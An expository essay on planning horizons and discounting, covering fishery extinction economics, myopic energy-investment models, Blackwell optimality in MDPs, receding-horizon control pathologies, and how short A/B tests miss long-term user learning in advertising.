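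As fish become scarce, fishing becomes unprofitable long before the stock is gone. According to the University of Washington, where Hilborn works, fleets in these fisheries would need 20% to 30% less fishing effort at the target stock to land the same catch or slightly less. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn accept that maximising discounted profit could deplete a stock in theory, but argue that it would not in many fisheries at reasonable discount rates and at current prices and costs.

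The discount rate can matter little in such estimates. Kompas (2010) found that the most profitable stock in a prawn fishery depended much more on the price of prawns and the cost of fuel. Given Clark's ratio, we should expect this of a fast-growing species. If a stock grows at 100% a year, doubling δ from 5% to 10% lowers the optimum in the model without costs only from 47.5% to 45% of capacity. The prawn result is therefore little evidence about how much the discount rate matters for slow-growing species such as whales.

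Clark replied in 2010 with the economists Gordon Munro and Rashid Sumaila. They argued that the fear of extinction under private ownership was not baseless, and that its limits had to be worked out fishery by fishery. Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton answered in a comment on their paper, *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, that nobody can presume extinction to be optimal. They showed that even with very slow growth and a much higher discount rate, the most profitable stock may be larger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch. Grafton, Kompas and colleagues (2010), in *Maximum economic yield*, also analysed the case in which the discount rate is above the growth rate. The last row of the table shows that if fishing stops being profitable at just over 40% of capacity, the company keeps more than half of its whales, although it discounts at twice their growth rate.

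The dispute then turned to the equation that relates catch to effort,

h = q·E^α·x^β

where E is fishing effort, such as days at sea, and q is a constant. Clark and his co-authors had set α to 1, so that twice the effort brings twice the catch. Their critics objected that they had estimated α from data instead. Clark answered that this made extinction easier to justify. If α + β is greater than 1, it is never optimal at any discount rate. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it optimal.

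This threshold exists because a fleet can shrink a stock only by taking more than the share that regrows each year. Taking a fixed share of the stock requires effort proportional to x^((1−β)/α), so the cost per fish is proportional to x^((1−α−β)/α). If α + β is above 1, that cost rises without limit as the stock shrinks. If the sum is exactly 1, the cost per fish stays the same however small the stock gets. For one of the four fisheries from 2007, the critics' own estimates of α and β added up to 1.

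This shows that their model does not rule out extinction for that fishery, but not that the fishery's actual prices and costs favour it. Both sides can be right, because the evidence that conservation pays comes from four fisheries at one set of prices, while Clark's conditions describe what would have to change for extinction to pay.

Harvesting costs protect some species less than they protect the stocks in the tuna fisheries. Herring and other schooling fish stay easy to catch as their numbers fall because they remain in dense groups, and so do some animals that retreat into a smaller area as they become rare. Buyers may also pay more for a rare species. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper 1988) shows that if a population cannot recover below some minimum size, extinction is optimal from a small enough starting stock at any discount rate. Even a very patient owner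 may then have no reason to rebuild a badly depleted population.

### Who bears the loss

Exterminating the whales makes sense by the owner's own measure. If the company invests the money from 50,000 whales at 10%, it earns the equivalent of 5,000 whales a year, compared with 1,250 from sustainable whaling. Its shareholders are richer in every later year, as long as the investment keeps earning 10%. Better forecasts or a longer planning window would not change the decision.

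The loss falls on people who have no share in the company's investments. Whalers and processing workers lose their trade, later generations lose the species, and people who value living whales have no way to pay the owner to keep them. A government that discounts at 2% would keep the whales at 30% of carrying capacity even if harvesting cost nothing, so the public and the company can disagree about how many whales to keep even if they agree on all the facts.

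Suppose each living whale is worth a yearly amount v to the public. The rule then becomes F′(x) + v/p = δ. With growth of 5% and a discount rate of 10%, keeping any whales is worthwhile only if the public values each living one at more than 5% of its sale price per year. If the public values each at 8%, the best stock is 30% of capacity. The company reaches the same decision only if somebody pays it that amount or forbids the harvest.

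An owner may discount the future heavily because it could lose its fishing rights. A company that discounts at 2% but faces an 8% yearly chance of losing its rights behaves like a secure owner who discounts at 10%. Securing its rights would be enough to change its plan, though this alone would not sway a company that can earn 10% on its money elsewhere. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn recommend secure rights, along with paying fishers from the higher profits that a rebuilt stock will bring.

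Rebuilding a depleted stock can take longer than such an owner will wait. Economists have estimated that southern bluefin tuna would need more than 20 years to approach its full economic potential. Income that arrives in 20 years is worth 67% as much as income today at a discount rate of 2%, but only 14% as much at 10%. In Clark's simplest model, an owner who wants a larger stock should stop fishing completely until the stock reaches its target. This would idle boats that have no other use. Clark, Francis Clarke and Gordon Munro modeled such a fleet in 1979 and found that it is usually better to keep it working while it wears out, which slows the recovery of the fish.

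### Power plants that outlast the plan

The fleet is also a slow stock, since an owner can buy boats much faster than they wear out. The same is true of power plants, which run for decades. Energy planners use models to work out which plants to build, and when, to meet demand at the lowest total cost. A model with perfect foresight optimises all the years together, while one with limited foresight optimises a few years at a time and carries the plants it has built into the next period.

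*European electricity sector decarbonization under different levels of foresight* (Gerbaulet, von Hirschhausen and colleagues, 2019) compares two versions of an investment model for 33 European countries. Both versions choose investments every five years until 2050, under a limit on carbon dioxide emissions that falls linearly to 2% of its starting level. The first version uses the whole path of the limit, while the second uses only the target for the next five years, to represent politicians who think about the next election and investors who distrust distant targets.

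Up to 2025, the two versions build similar amounts of gas-fired capacity. They then diverge:

| Year | New gas plants, limited foresight | New gas plants, perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 56 GW | 34 GW |
| 2035 | 59 GW | 6 GW |

The model with limited foresight builds 75 GW more in those two years, then stops building gas plants. Within each five-year period, gas is a sensible choice because it replaces coal and emits less. But long before the new plants wear out, the emissions limit becomes too tight for them to run much. Gerbaulet and colleagues describe most of the additional plants as possibly stranded, since a planner who anticipated the later limits would not have built them.

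Short foresight does little harm if the future resembles the present. *Which model features matter?* (2020) compared power market models and found that versions with and without foresight gave similar results when the carbon price followed its standard path or a higher one. When the price started low and rose slowly, one model without foresight built new coal plants, which covered 10% to 20% of demand from 2035 onward. The models with perfect foresight relied on gas instead, because later carbon prices would make coal unprofitable.

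The harm from short foresight also depends on how quickly a planner can correct a mistake. Mannhardt, Gabrielli and Sansavini (2024), in *Understanding the vicious cycle of myopic foresight and constrained technology deployment*, varied foresight and the speed of deployment separately in a model of European electricity and heating from 2022 to 2050. The planner could foresee either the whole period or four years. It could either build any amount of capacity at once or expand each technology only as fast as the industry's experience of installing it allowed. The total carbon dioxide budget was 9.9 billion tonnes in all cases.

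Three of the four combinations stayed within the budget. With four years of foresight and no limit on construction, the planner reacted late but could build fast enough to catch up. With full foresight and slow construction, it started early enough. With both short foresight and slow construction, it exceeded the budget by 26%. It did not foresee the overshoot until about 2025, when it could no longer replace the fossil plants fast enough, and it used up the budget around 2030. It then overcorrected, and in 2050 it had over 60% more renewable capacity than the planner with full foresight and unlimited construction. Its cumulative cost was 23% higher, although part of that difference comes from the construction limits.

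Mannhardt and colleagues also started the model in 2016 and compared its results with what Europe did. By the end of 2021, Europe's emissions had reached 9.5 billion tonnes. The planner with short foresight and slow construction emitted 10.5 billion, and the planner with neither limit emitted 6.8 billion. Europe's emissions were closer to the first planner's, but the two planners differ in both foresight and construction speed, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

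Ten years of foresight kept the planner within its budget for a wide range of construction speeds. Four years were enough if every technology could expand as fast as solar power has in the past. A suitable carbon price also worked fairly well without longer foresight. This price is the amount that each additional tonne emitted now adds to later costs, calculated from a plan with full foresight. Charging the short-sighted planner this price has much the same effect as a terminal value.

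But the price has to reflect how slowly the system can change. Prices from a plan that assumed unlimited construction rose from 43 to 168 euros a tonne, and the short-sighted planner still exceeded the budget by 29% to 83%. A plan with realistic limits on construction gave prices from 107 to 418 euros at the reference construction speed. Prices calculated this way kept the overshoot below 10%.

Short foresight costs much more in some cases than in others. *Myopic versus perfect foresight target setting for Indonesia's net zero electricity transition* (Yuwono, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) compares emission targets set without regard to later decades with targets optimised up to 2100. The short-sighted targets raised the additional cost of the transition by about 3% to 4% in three scenarios and by 32% in the fourth, where the model also built more gas plants early on.

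Even a model with perfect foresight can give little weight to later decades if it discounts heavily, as Clark's whale owner does. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a cost of 1,000 euros in 2050 counts as 671 euros in 2010 at a discount rate of 1%, 142 at 5% and 22 at 10%. It reports that rates between 2% and 10% are common in energy models and that higher rates often delay low-carbon technologies, which is why some modellers do not discount at all.

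## How long a horizon is long enough

Suppose an agent can earn 1 at every step forever, or earn nothing for L steps and then 2 at every step forever. The first option has a discounted value of 1/(1−γ) and the second 2γ^L/(1−γ), so the agent chooses to wait if γ is above 2^(−1/L). Its effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), must therefore exceed about 15 steps for a delay of 10 steps, and about 145 for a delay of 100. An agent with a fixed window and no discount must look more than 2L steps ahead, because it first has to make up for the L steps without income.

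The required horizon also depends on how much the agent gains by waiting. If the later income were 1.01 instead of 2, a delay of 10 steps would require an effective horizon of about 1,005 steps. An agent with a shorter horizon would choose wrongly, but it would lose only 1% of its long-run income.

### The Blackwell threshold

In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal. A designer can't tell from the theorem which γ to use, because a policy can be optimal at one γ and stop being optimal at a higher one. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove that every finite MDP has a Blackwell threshold, a value of γ above which every discount-optimal policy is also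 Blackwell-optimal.

The proof compares policies in pairs. The value of a fixed policy solves a set of linear equations with γ as a coefficient, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many. A finite MDP has finitely many states and finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state, so there is a last γ below 1 at which any two of these policies swap ranks. Above it, the ranking is fixed. In the example above, the difference is (2γ^L − 1)/(1−γ), which is zero only at γ = 2^(−1/L).

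The argument fails if the agent has infinitely many options. Suppose it could choose any delay L and then earn a reward of 2 − 1/L at every step. The best delay would keep growing as γ approached 1, so no single choice would be optimal for all discount factors close to 1.

A Blackwell-optimal policy also earns the highest possible long-run average. The reverse is not true, because what happens in any finite period doesn't affect the average. A policy that wastes its first thousand steps has the same long-run average as one that starts earning immediately.

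### How close to 1 the threshold can be

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, calculate how long the effective horizon may have to be in MDPs and certain two-player games. They assume n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. They need some such assumption because rewards that differ by an arbitrarily small amount can push the threshold arbitrarily close to 1.

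If transitions are random, the required horizon can grow exponentially with the number of states. In the seven-state version of the worst case that Allamigeon and colleagues construct, with M = 10 and W = 1, the agent can either do nothing or collect 1 and start a chain of six steps, each of which has a 10% chance of going wrong. If any step goes well, the agent returns to the start. If all six go wrong, it ends up in a state where it loses 1 at every step forever.

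Each gamble earns 1 and carries a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent loss. The agent declines only if it values that loss at more than a million. This requires an effective horizon of over a million steps, although the chain is only six steps long. Each additional state multiplies the required horizon by ten. In general, the worst case requires a horizon of more than (2W−1)·M^(n−1) steps.

Allamigeon and colleagues also prove that an effective horizon of 1 + 4W·M^(n−1)·B steps is always enough, where B is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1 and grows roughly like 2^n. With the example's numbers, this is 280 million steps. Whether any system needs the extra factor B is an open problem.

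When every action has a deterministic outcome, the required horizon grows more slowly, but it can still be much longer than any time scale in the system. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or go around a loop that gives a reward of −1 on each of ten steps and then +1 on each of eleven. The rewards around the loop add up to 1, but the negative ones come first. The agent will enter the loop only if its effective horizon is at least about 111 steps. With 100 negative rewards followed by 101 positive ones, it needs about 10,100 steps, so the required horizon grows with the square of the loop's length.

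Other sequences of rewards are worse. A loop is worth entering if the polynomial with its rewards as coefficients is positive at γ, so the threshold is the polynomial's largest root below 1. Allamigeon and colleagues adapt known polynomials with small coefficients and a root extremely close to 1. For a fixed W, they find that the longest horizon any deterministic system with n states can require lies between

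exp(c₁·(n log n)^(1/3)) and exp(c₂·√n·log n)

for some constants c₁ and c₂. Both grow faster than any fixed power of n but more slowly than an exponential in n.

In deterministic systems, an agent that only needs the best long-run average can use a shorter horizon. About ⅔·W·n³ steps are enough, or about 6,200 for the system with the 21-step loop. The horizon can't be shortened this way in random systems, because the gamble above also changes the long-run average.

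These bounds are rarely practical for choosing γ, because standard algorithms may need more computation as the effective horizon grows. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a method that finds a Blackwell-optimal policy without choosing any γ, by solving 3(n + 1) linear programmes in sequence. They knew of no public implementation of it.

### When the later future stops mattering

The Blackwell threshold concerns the whole policy, but an agent only has to choose its next action. Looking a limited distance ahead is sometimes enough to settle that choice, whatever happens later. Operations researchers call a result that shows this a planning-horizon theorem.

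Harvey Wagner and Thomson Whitin proved a famous one in 1958, for a firm that buys stock to meet known demand. Suppose each order costs 100 regardless of its size, and keeping a unit in storage costs 1 a week. Customers want 50 units in week 1, 40 in week 2 and 70 in week 3. The firm should order only when its stock runs out, so each order covers a whole number of weeks, which leaves four possible plans:

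| Weeks with an order | Ordering cost | Storage cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| 1 and 2 | 200 | 70 | 270 |
| 1 and 3 | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The best plan is to order 90 units now and order again in week 3. Wagner and Whitin proved that if the best plan for the first t weeks includes an order in week t, then some best plan for any longer period also includes an order in that week. The firm can therefore order 90 units now without a forecast for week 4 or beyond. If an earlier order also had to cover demand after week 3, the firm would carry even more stock into week 3 and would save even more by ordering that week.

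The theorem assumes a constant price per unit. If the firm expected a large price rise in week 10, it might want to stock up now. The three-week view is also specific to these costs. If demand were a tenth as large, storage would be cheap relative to ordering, and the firm would have to look further ahead before later demand stopped mattering.

Jeremy Shapiro proved a similar result for discounted MDPs in 1968. Once the planning window exceeds some length, the first action of every optimal plan is also optimal for the infinite future. A simple estimate shows why. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after step N is worth at most γ^N/(1−γ) today. Let Δ be the amount by which the best first action beats the second best over the infinite future. The N-step planner must choose correctly if

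γ^N/(1−γ) < Δ

With Δ = 0.1, this takes 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 688 for γ = 0.99. Halving Δ adds only about 7 steps in the first case and 69 in the second. The designer usually does not know Δ in advance, but the planner can lengthen its window until its preferred action leads every other action by more than γ^N/(1−γ).

### Turnpikes and early exits

Without discounting, γ^N stays at 1 and this guarantee no longer holds. Long plans of different lengths may still begin in the same way because of the turnpike property. An optimal plan first approaches the best steady state, stays close to it for most of the time, and may leave it just before the end. The property is named after the American toll motorway, which is worth a detour on a long journey but not on a short one.

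In the simplest case, suppose every step far from the best state costs at least δ more than a step at that state, while moving to the best state and staying there costs at most C more in total than starting there. An optimal plan can then spend at most C/δ steps far from the best state, however long the plan is. It uses some of these steps to reach that state and may use the rest at the end, when staying nearby would cost more than it saves over the remaining steps. This is why the three-step plan for the doubling system let the state grow at the end.

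*Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (Melhani, Grüne and colleagues, 2026) shows such an exit in a model of COVID-19 in Italy in early 2021. Each day the controller chooses how many people to vaccinate and how much social contact to allow, from a hard lockdown to full opening. Its objective penalises lost economic output, deaths, hospital patients above 25,000, vaccinations and abrupt changes of policy. The best steady state, with no infections and no restrictions, is unstable because a few new cases would start another wave.

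Melhani and colleagues computed plans of 30, 60, 90 and 120 days from the same starting point. All four begin with the same lockdown, which the researchers call the turnpike. Each plan then reopens the economy too early as its last day approaches, because its calculation leaves out infections after that day. A government that followed the 30-day plan to the end would therefore lift restrictions while the disease was still spreading.

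A controller that replans every day avoids reopening early, because the early reopening in its plan always stays in the future. With a horizon of 35 days, the controller kept the lockdown for about 45 days and then reopened gradually. The number of hospital patients never exceeded 22,859.

Melhani and colleagues then simulated 149 days with six horizons from 7 to 70 days. The total cost was lowest at 35 days and varied by less than 0.15%, so they conclude that the controller is robust to the choice of horizon.

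That percentage makes the differences look smaller than they are, because the total includes early deaths that mostly cannot be prevented by any plan. In the model's units, the roughly 350 deaths on the first day add a penalty of about 12 million, while a day of full lockdown adds 8,000. The 7-day controller's total penalty is about 268,000 higher than the 35-day controller's, which is equivalent to 33 days of full lockdown. The excess falls to about five days of lockdown with a 14-day horizon, and to less than half a day from 28 days onward. A four-week horizon is therefore about long enough here, but a one-week horizon is too short. The starting point also favours short horizons, because hospitals are already so full that even a one-week plan includes a lockdown.

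### Replanning that postpones forever

Replanning does not always remove the effects of a finite horizon. Suppose an agent can either wait, which earns 0.1, or start a two-step cycle that loses 1 and then earns 2. Repeating the cycle earns an average of 0.5 a step. The best three-step plan contains one cycle and one wait, and earns 1.1 in either order. If the optimiser puts the wait first, the agent waits, replans from the same position and waits again. It earns 0.1 a step forever, although every plan it makes includes the cycle. The same can happen with a horizon of 101 steps, where the best plan has fifty cycles and one wait.

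In this version, a slight discount breaks the tie in favour of starting the cycle. But Müller and Grüne (2016), in *Economic model predictive control without terminal constraints for optimal periodic behavior*, give a counterexample where waiting is strictly better at every odd horizon. Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation*, use it with the following numbers. The agent starts in state A, where waiting costs 1 and moving to state B also costs 1. Moving from B to C is free, and moving back costs 1.5. Once the agent leaves A, it alternates between B and C at an average cost of 0.75 a step.

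| Horizon | Cost of leaving now | Cost of waiting one step first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 74.5 | 75.5 |
| 101 | 76 | 75.5 |

With an odd horizon, a plan that leaves immediately ends with the high-penalty move from C to B. Waiting one step makes the plan end with the zero-penalty move instead, which lowers the total penalty by 0.5 however long the plan is. The agent therefore waits, faces the same choice at the next step, and keeps waiting forever, with a penalty of 1 per step. An engineer who tried horizons of 5, 11, 21 and 51 steps would see no improvement, even though a horizon of 2 would have worked perfectly.

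One remedy is to carry out more of each plan. If the agent executes two steps before it replans, it waits once, moves to B and cycles from then on. Müller and Grüne proposed this method, setting the number of executed steps to the length of the best cycle. The designer must know that length, which may change whenever prices or equipment do. According to *On stability and non-averaged performance of economic MPC with terminal conditions* (2026), the method makes the system converge to the best cycle but does not necessarily make that cycle stable, so a small disturbance could still cause a large detour on the way back.

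Schwenkel and colleagues' method does not require knowing the cycle. It reduces the weights linearly, from 1 for the present step to 1/N for the last of N steps. With three steps, the weights are 1, ⅔ and ⅓. Leaving now then costs 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, while waiting costs 1 + 0.67 + 0 = 1.67, so the agent leaves. Schwenkel and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that a long enough horizon brings the average cost as close to the optimum as desired.

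Exponential discounting with a fixed γ gives no such guarantee. Its weights never add up to more than 1/(1−γ), which may be too little to justify an approach to the best cycle that is long or incurs large losses. Linear weights add up to (N + 1)/2, which grows without limit. But they give a weaker turnpike property, because the number of steps a plan spends away from the best cycle may grow with the square root of N.

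A correct terminal value also solves the problem. Being in C is worse than being in B by 0.75, because the high-cost move comes next. If the planner adds 0.75 to the cost of every plan that ends in C, leaving now still has a total cost of 2.5 over three steps, but waiting has a total cost of 2.75. Requiring each plan to end on some good cycle is not enough. In a related example from *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (2020), every plan has to join a periodic path, but a planner with a two-step horizon still stays where it is forever.

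### Time inconsistency

At every step, the waiting agent plans to leave A at the next step, but when that step comes, it replans and waits again. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this pattern in 1955 for people who spread their spending over time. A plan is time-consistent if an agent that reconsiders it later by the same rule would still follow it. Strotz showed that if an outcome's weight depends only on its delay, plans are generally time-consistent only when each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor.

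Exponential discounting meets this condition, so how the agent ranks two future outcomes does not change as they approach. With a receding window, an outcome just beyond the edge has no weight now but full weight at the next step. In the example, the plan excludes the expensive last move while the agent intends to leave at the next step, then includes it when that step arrives.

An agent with a fixed deadline is also time-consistent, because it weights losses by the date on which they occur, not by how far ahead they are. If it starts in A with 101 steps left, it waits one step and then leaves with 100 left, for a total loss of 75.5. An agent with a receding window of 101 steps has a loss of 101 over the same period.

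Strotz considered two solutions. A person can commit to a plan in advance, as the agent does on a small scale when it executes two steps before replanning. Or the person can predict how they will choose later and pick the best plan they will actually follow.

Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, explain why the second solution makes little sense for a moving horizon. To predict tomorrow's choice, an investor has to consider everything up to tomorrow's horizon, which is a day beyond today's. Predicting the next day's choice adds another day, and so on, until the horizon is no longer limited. They therefore study investors who make a new plan each time without predicting their later choices. Bank regulators also use moving horizons, which under Basel II are ten days for market risk and a year for credit and operational risk.

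Cohen and Elliott show that such decisions are not time-consistent in general, but that under certain conditions on the available plans they have a weaker property called dependability. The investor's eventual actions are then worth at least as much, by today's measure, as the plan made today. The waiting agent does not have this guarantee. Its three-step plan has a predicted cost of 2, but the actual cost over those steps is 3.

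### Problems that need almost no foresight

The length of the horizon makes no difference in some problems, the best known being that of an investor who maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth. Each round multiplies wealth by some factor, so the logarithm of final wealth is the logarithm of initial wealth plus one term per round. If the investor's choices don't affect later opportunities, each term depends only on the decision in its own round, and the investor can maximise each term separately.

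Suppose an investor wants to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, and each round offers a bet that doubles the stake with a probability of 60% and loses it otherwise. Staking a fraction f of their wealth adds 0.6·ln(1 + f) + 0.4·ln(1 − f) to that expectation. This amount is highest at f = 20%, so the best stake is 20% whether one round remains or a thousand. With trading fees, the investor could no longer choose each round's investments separately, because today's purchases would affect the cost of rearranging the portfolio tomorrow.

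An investor who maximises expected wealth stakes everything in every round and has a 99.4% chance of being ruined within ten rounds. Changing the horizon would not make the investor more cautious, because the recklessness comes from using expected wealth as the measure of success.

Matthew Sobel described a larger class of such problems in 1981. In these problems, the reward is the sum of one part that depends on the action and another that depends on the state, and the next state depends only on the action and chance. The agent can then score each action by adding its own reward to the discounted expected state reward one step later. If the action with the highest score is always available again at the next step, repeating it forever is optimal.

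A shop buys a product for 1 and sells it for 2. Storing an unsold unit overnight costs 0.1, daily demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and γ is 0.99 a day. Each leftover unit saves the shop a purchase tomorrow, so it is worth 0.99 today. A shop that counts this value should restock to 90 units every morning, which is also the best policy over an infinite horizon.

Sobel called such solutions myopic, but they require one step of foresight. A strictly myopic agent, with γ = 0, gives the leftovers no value and stocks only 48 units.

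### Short horizons for inaccurate models

All the results so far assume that the planner's model is correct. With an inaccurate model, a longer horizon can make performance worse, because the planner relies on the model for more steps. In 2015 Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza and colleagues found that an agent that estimates an MDP from limited data can do better by planning with a lower γ than the one used to evaluate it.

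They compare the effect to overfitting in statistics. A higher γ allows more policies to be optimal for some possible model, so the agent is more likely to pick one that only looks good because of errors in its data. Their bound on the loss has two parts. Let H be the effective horizon that matters to the designer, h the shorter one that the agent plans with, and e a measure of the estimation error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

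(H − h) + 2e·h²

The first part is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and the second is the loss from using a wrong model. If we treat the error e as constant, the bound is lowest at h = 1/(4e), or 25 steps for e = 0.01. The error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data would halve e and justify a horizon of 50 steps. The best horizon may differ, because this calculation only minimises an upper bound on the loss.

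Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2023), in *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems*, consider planners that also have a terminal value. Such a planner has two sources of error, and lengthening its horizon exchanges one for the other. In a simplified form of their result, the combined error is proportional to

(p − m)·q^(N−1) + m

Here p is the error in the terminal value, m is the error that the wrong model would cause over an infinite horizon, and q is a number below 1. By this measure, an intermediate horizon is never the best choice, because every additional step helps if p is larger than m and does harm if p is smaller. When p is smaller, the best horizon is a single step.

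The one-state system x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), with stage cost x² + 3u², shows both cases. Suppose the planner's model has a growth factor of 1.8 instead of 2. The lowest possible total cost from x = 1 is 10.3, and the planner achieves the following:

| Terminal value | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (10.3x²) | 10.8 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| Too low (4x²) | 74 | 13.4 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
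| None | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded | 11.7 |

If the planner has the correct terminal value, which an agent might learn from experience with the real system, a longer horizon only adds more model error. A longer horizon can help when the terminal value is poor, because even an inaccurate model then predicts the future better than the terminal value does. Without a terminal value, the planner needs a longer horizon just to keep the system stable, and Shi and colleagues prove that their bound always improves as the horizon grows in this case.

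They tested the prediction on 25 simulated controllers for random systems with ten state variables. Most performed best with a horizon of one step or with the longest horizon. A few did best with two or three steps, but the advantage was small. Performance stopped changing soon after the horizon exceeded five steps, which is how long these systems need for their two inputs to steer all ten variables.

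If a controller keeps improving its model while it operates, its best horizon changes too. Shi and colleagues analyse such a controller, which starts with little data and has no terminal value. With a fixed horizon, its guaranteed average performance always stays some distance from the optimum. That gap shrinks to zero over time if the horizon grows with the logarithm of the controller's running time.

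## Products judged over weeks whose users change over months

Online companies usually use an A/B test to decide whether to launch a change to a product. They show the new version to a random group of users, keep another group on the old version, and launch the change if the first group's metrics are better. A company that tests for 14 days and ignores everything after that has a planning horizon of 14 days. But the system it acts on includes its users' habits and their trust in the product, which may take months to settle.

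### What a 14-day test misses

Suppose a change gradually shifts some habit, such as how often people click on ads, with a time constant of 60 days. The gap y between the habit and its final level then obeys dy/dt = −y/60 and shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/60). The share of the final effect that has appeared by day t is therefore

1 − e^(−t/60)

On day 14 this is 1 − e^(−0.233), or about 21%. A test that averages its results over all 14 days measures only about 11%, because habits change little in the first week.

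Suppose a website adds more ads. Revenue rises by 5% immediately, but users slowly learn to ignore the ads, which eventually costs the site 10% of its original revenue. The percentage change in revenue on day t is 5 − 10·(1 − e^(−t/60)).

| Length of test | Share of the habit effect on the last day | Average share during the test | Average change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 21% | 11% | +3.9% |
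| 30 days | 39% | 21% | +2.9% |
| 60 days | 63% | 37% | +1.3% |
| 90 days | 78% | 48% | +0.2% |
| 180 days | 95% | 68% | −1.8% |

The daily gain is gone by day 42, and by day 96 the losses have cancelled the earlier gains. Revenue then settles 5% below where it started. The extra ads would pass even a 90-day test if it were judged only on the average. A change passes a 14-day test if its eventual loss is less than about nine times its immediate gain.

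The company can also repeat the mistake without noticing. When it tests the next increase in ads, both groups consist of users who have already experienced the previous one, so the resulting decline affects both equally and doesn't show up in the comparison. Every launch looks like an improvement while revenue falls. To see the decline, the company would have to keep some users on the old version throughout.

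Short tests can also reject good changes. *Novelty and Primacy*, a 2021 paper on online experiments, distinguishes two kinds of user learning that can skew a test when a change's effect depends on how new it is to users. People may try a new button out of curiosity and then forget it, so a short test can overestimate its effect. They may also struggle with a new menu for a few weeks before they prefer it, so a short test can underestimate its effect.

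### Google's experiments with advertising load

Google's search advertising team found that running a longer test was not enough to measure users' learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the immediate effect of a change drifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system. Users' learning is often much smaller than the immediate effect, so even a little drift can hide it. The team tried to correct for the drift with statistical models and found this basically impossible.

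They redesigned the experiments instead. One group sees the new version, B, for months while the other sees the old version, A. Then both groups see the same version for a while, so any difference that remains between them must come from what users learned earlier.

This design gives no results until the treatment ends, so the team added a second experiment. Each day they draw a fresh random set of users from a large pool that normally sees A, and show them B for that day only. They compare these users with the group that has seen B all along. Both groups see B today, so the difference between them measures learning as it happens. (The "users" are really cookies, the identifiers that websites store in a browser.)

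Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the results for ten changes to how many ads Google showed and how it ranked them. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually to a new level. Exponential curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well, which is the behaviour assumed in the 60-day example. Users learned slowly enough that the team usually ran the treatment for about three months.

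A company that knew the learning rate could in principle stop earlier and extrapolate. If the time constant were 60 days, the company would multiply the learning measured on day 14 by 4.8 to estimate the final effect. But this would also multiply the measurement error by 4.8, so the company would need about 23 times as many users for the same precision.

The main cause of the learning was the quality of the ads that people had seen or clicked before. According to the team's conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), relevant ads with good landing pages made users more likely to look at ads in future, and poor ones made them less likely to. The team used this finding to build a model that predicts the long-term effect of a change from short-term measurements. Such a model serves as a terminal value because it estimates what happens after the test ends. The model had little data because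 each data point took a three-month study, and the effects of interface changes were much harder to predict than those of ad changes.

Google made two large changes as a result. In 2011 it changed the auction that decides which ads appear, so that the ranking accounts for an ad's long-term effect on users. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

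In *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, the independent researcher Gwern quotes the paper's account of how Google introduced one of the reductions over ten weeks, extending it to another tenth of its traffic each week. The share of ads that people clicked rose immediately in each group and then kept climbing. Google estimated that revenue would be higher in the long run even with fewer ads. Gwern objects that the paper does not show how much of the gain came from more clicks per search and how much from people searching more often.

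Other companies have measured the total effect on use. Gwern's review lists a randomised experiment at the music service Pandora, run from June 2014 to April 2016, which found that audio ads had a 7.5% effect on listening time. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the density of ads to see how members' behaviour changed over time, and Gwern puts the effect on their activity at 12%.

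Gwern also tested banner ads on his website for 288 days, switching them on and off in random two-day blocks. He estimated that showing ads to every visitor would reduce total traffic by 14%. He compared whole days rather than individual visitors, so he could count readers who never arrived because nobody shared a link with them. But two-day blocks are a poor way to detect slow changes in habit, since a regular reader who gradually loses interest because of the ads will also visit less on the days without them.

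### Fewer notifications

An app that sends more notifications gets more visits today, but its users may learn to ignore them or turn them off. Once a user turns them off, the app has little chance of reversing that, because it can no longer send that user better notifications.

Predicted clicks are a poor guide to which notifications are worth sending. Someone who opens Instagram every morning may click on a notification but would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a model for Instagram that instead estimates how much difference each notification makes. By sending only those with a large effect, the company cut notifications substantially compared with a click-based model and saw no decline in engagement.

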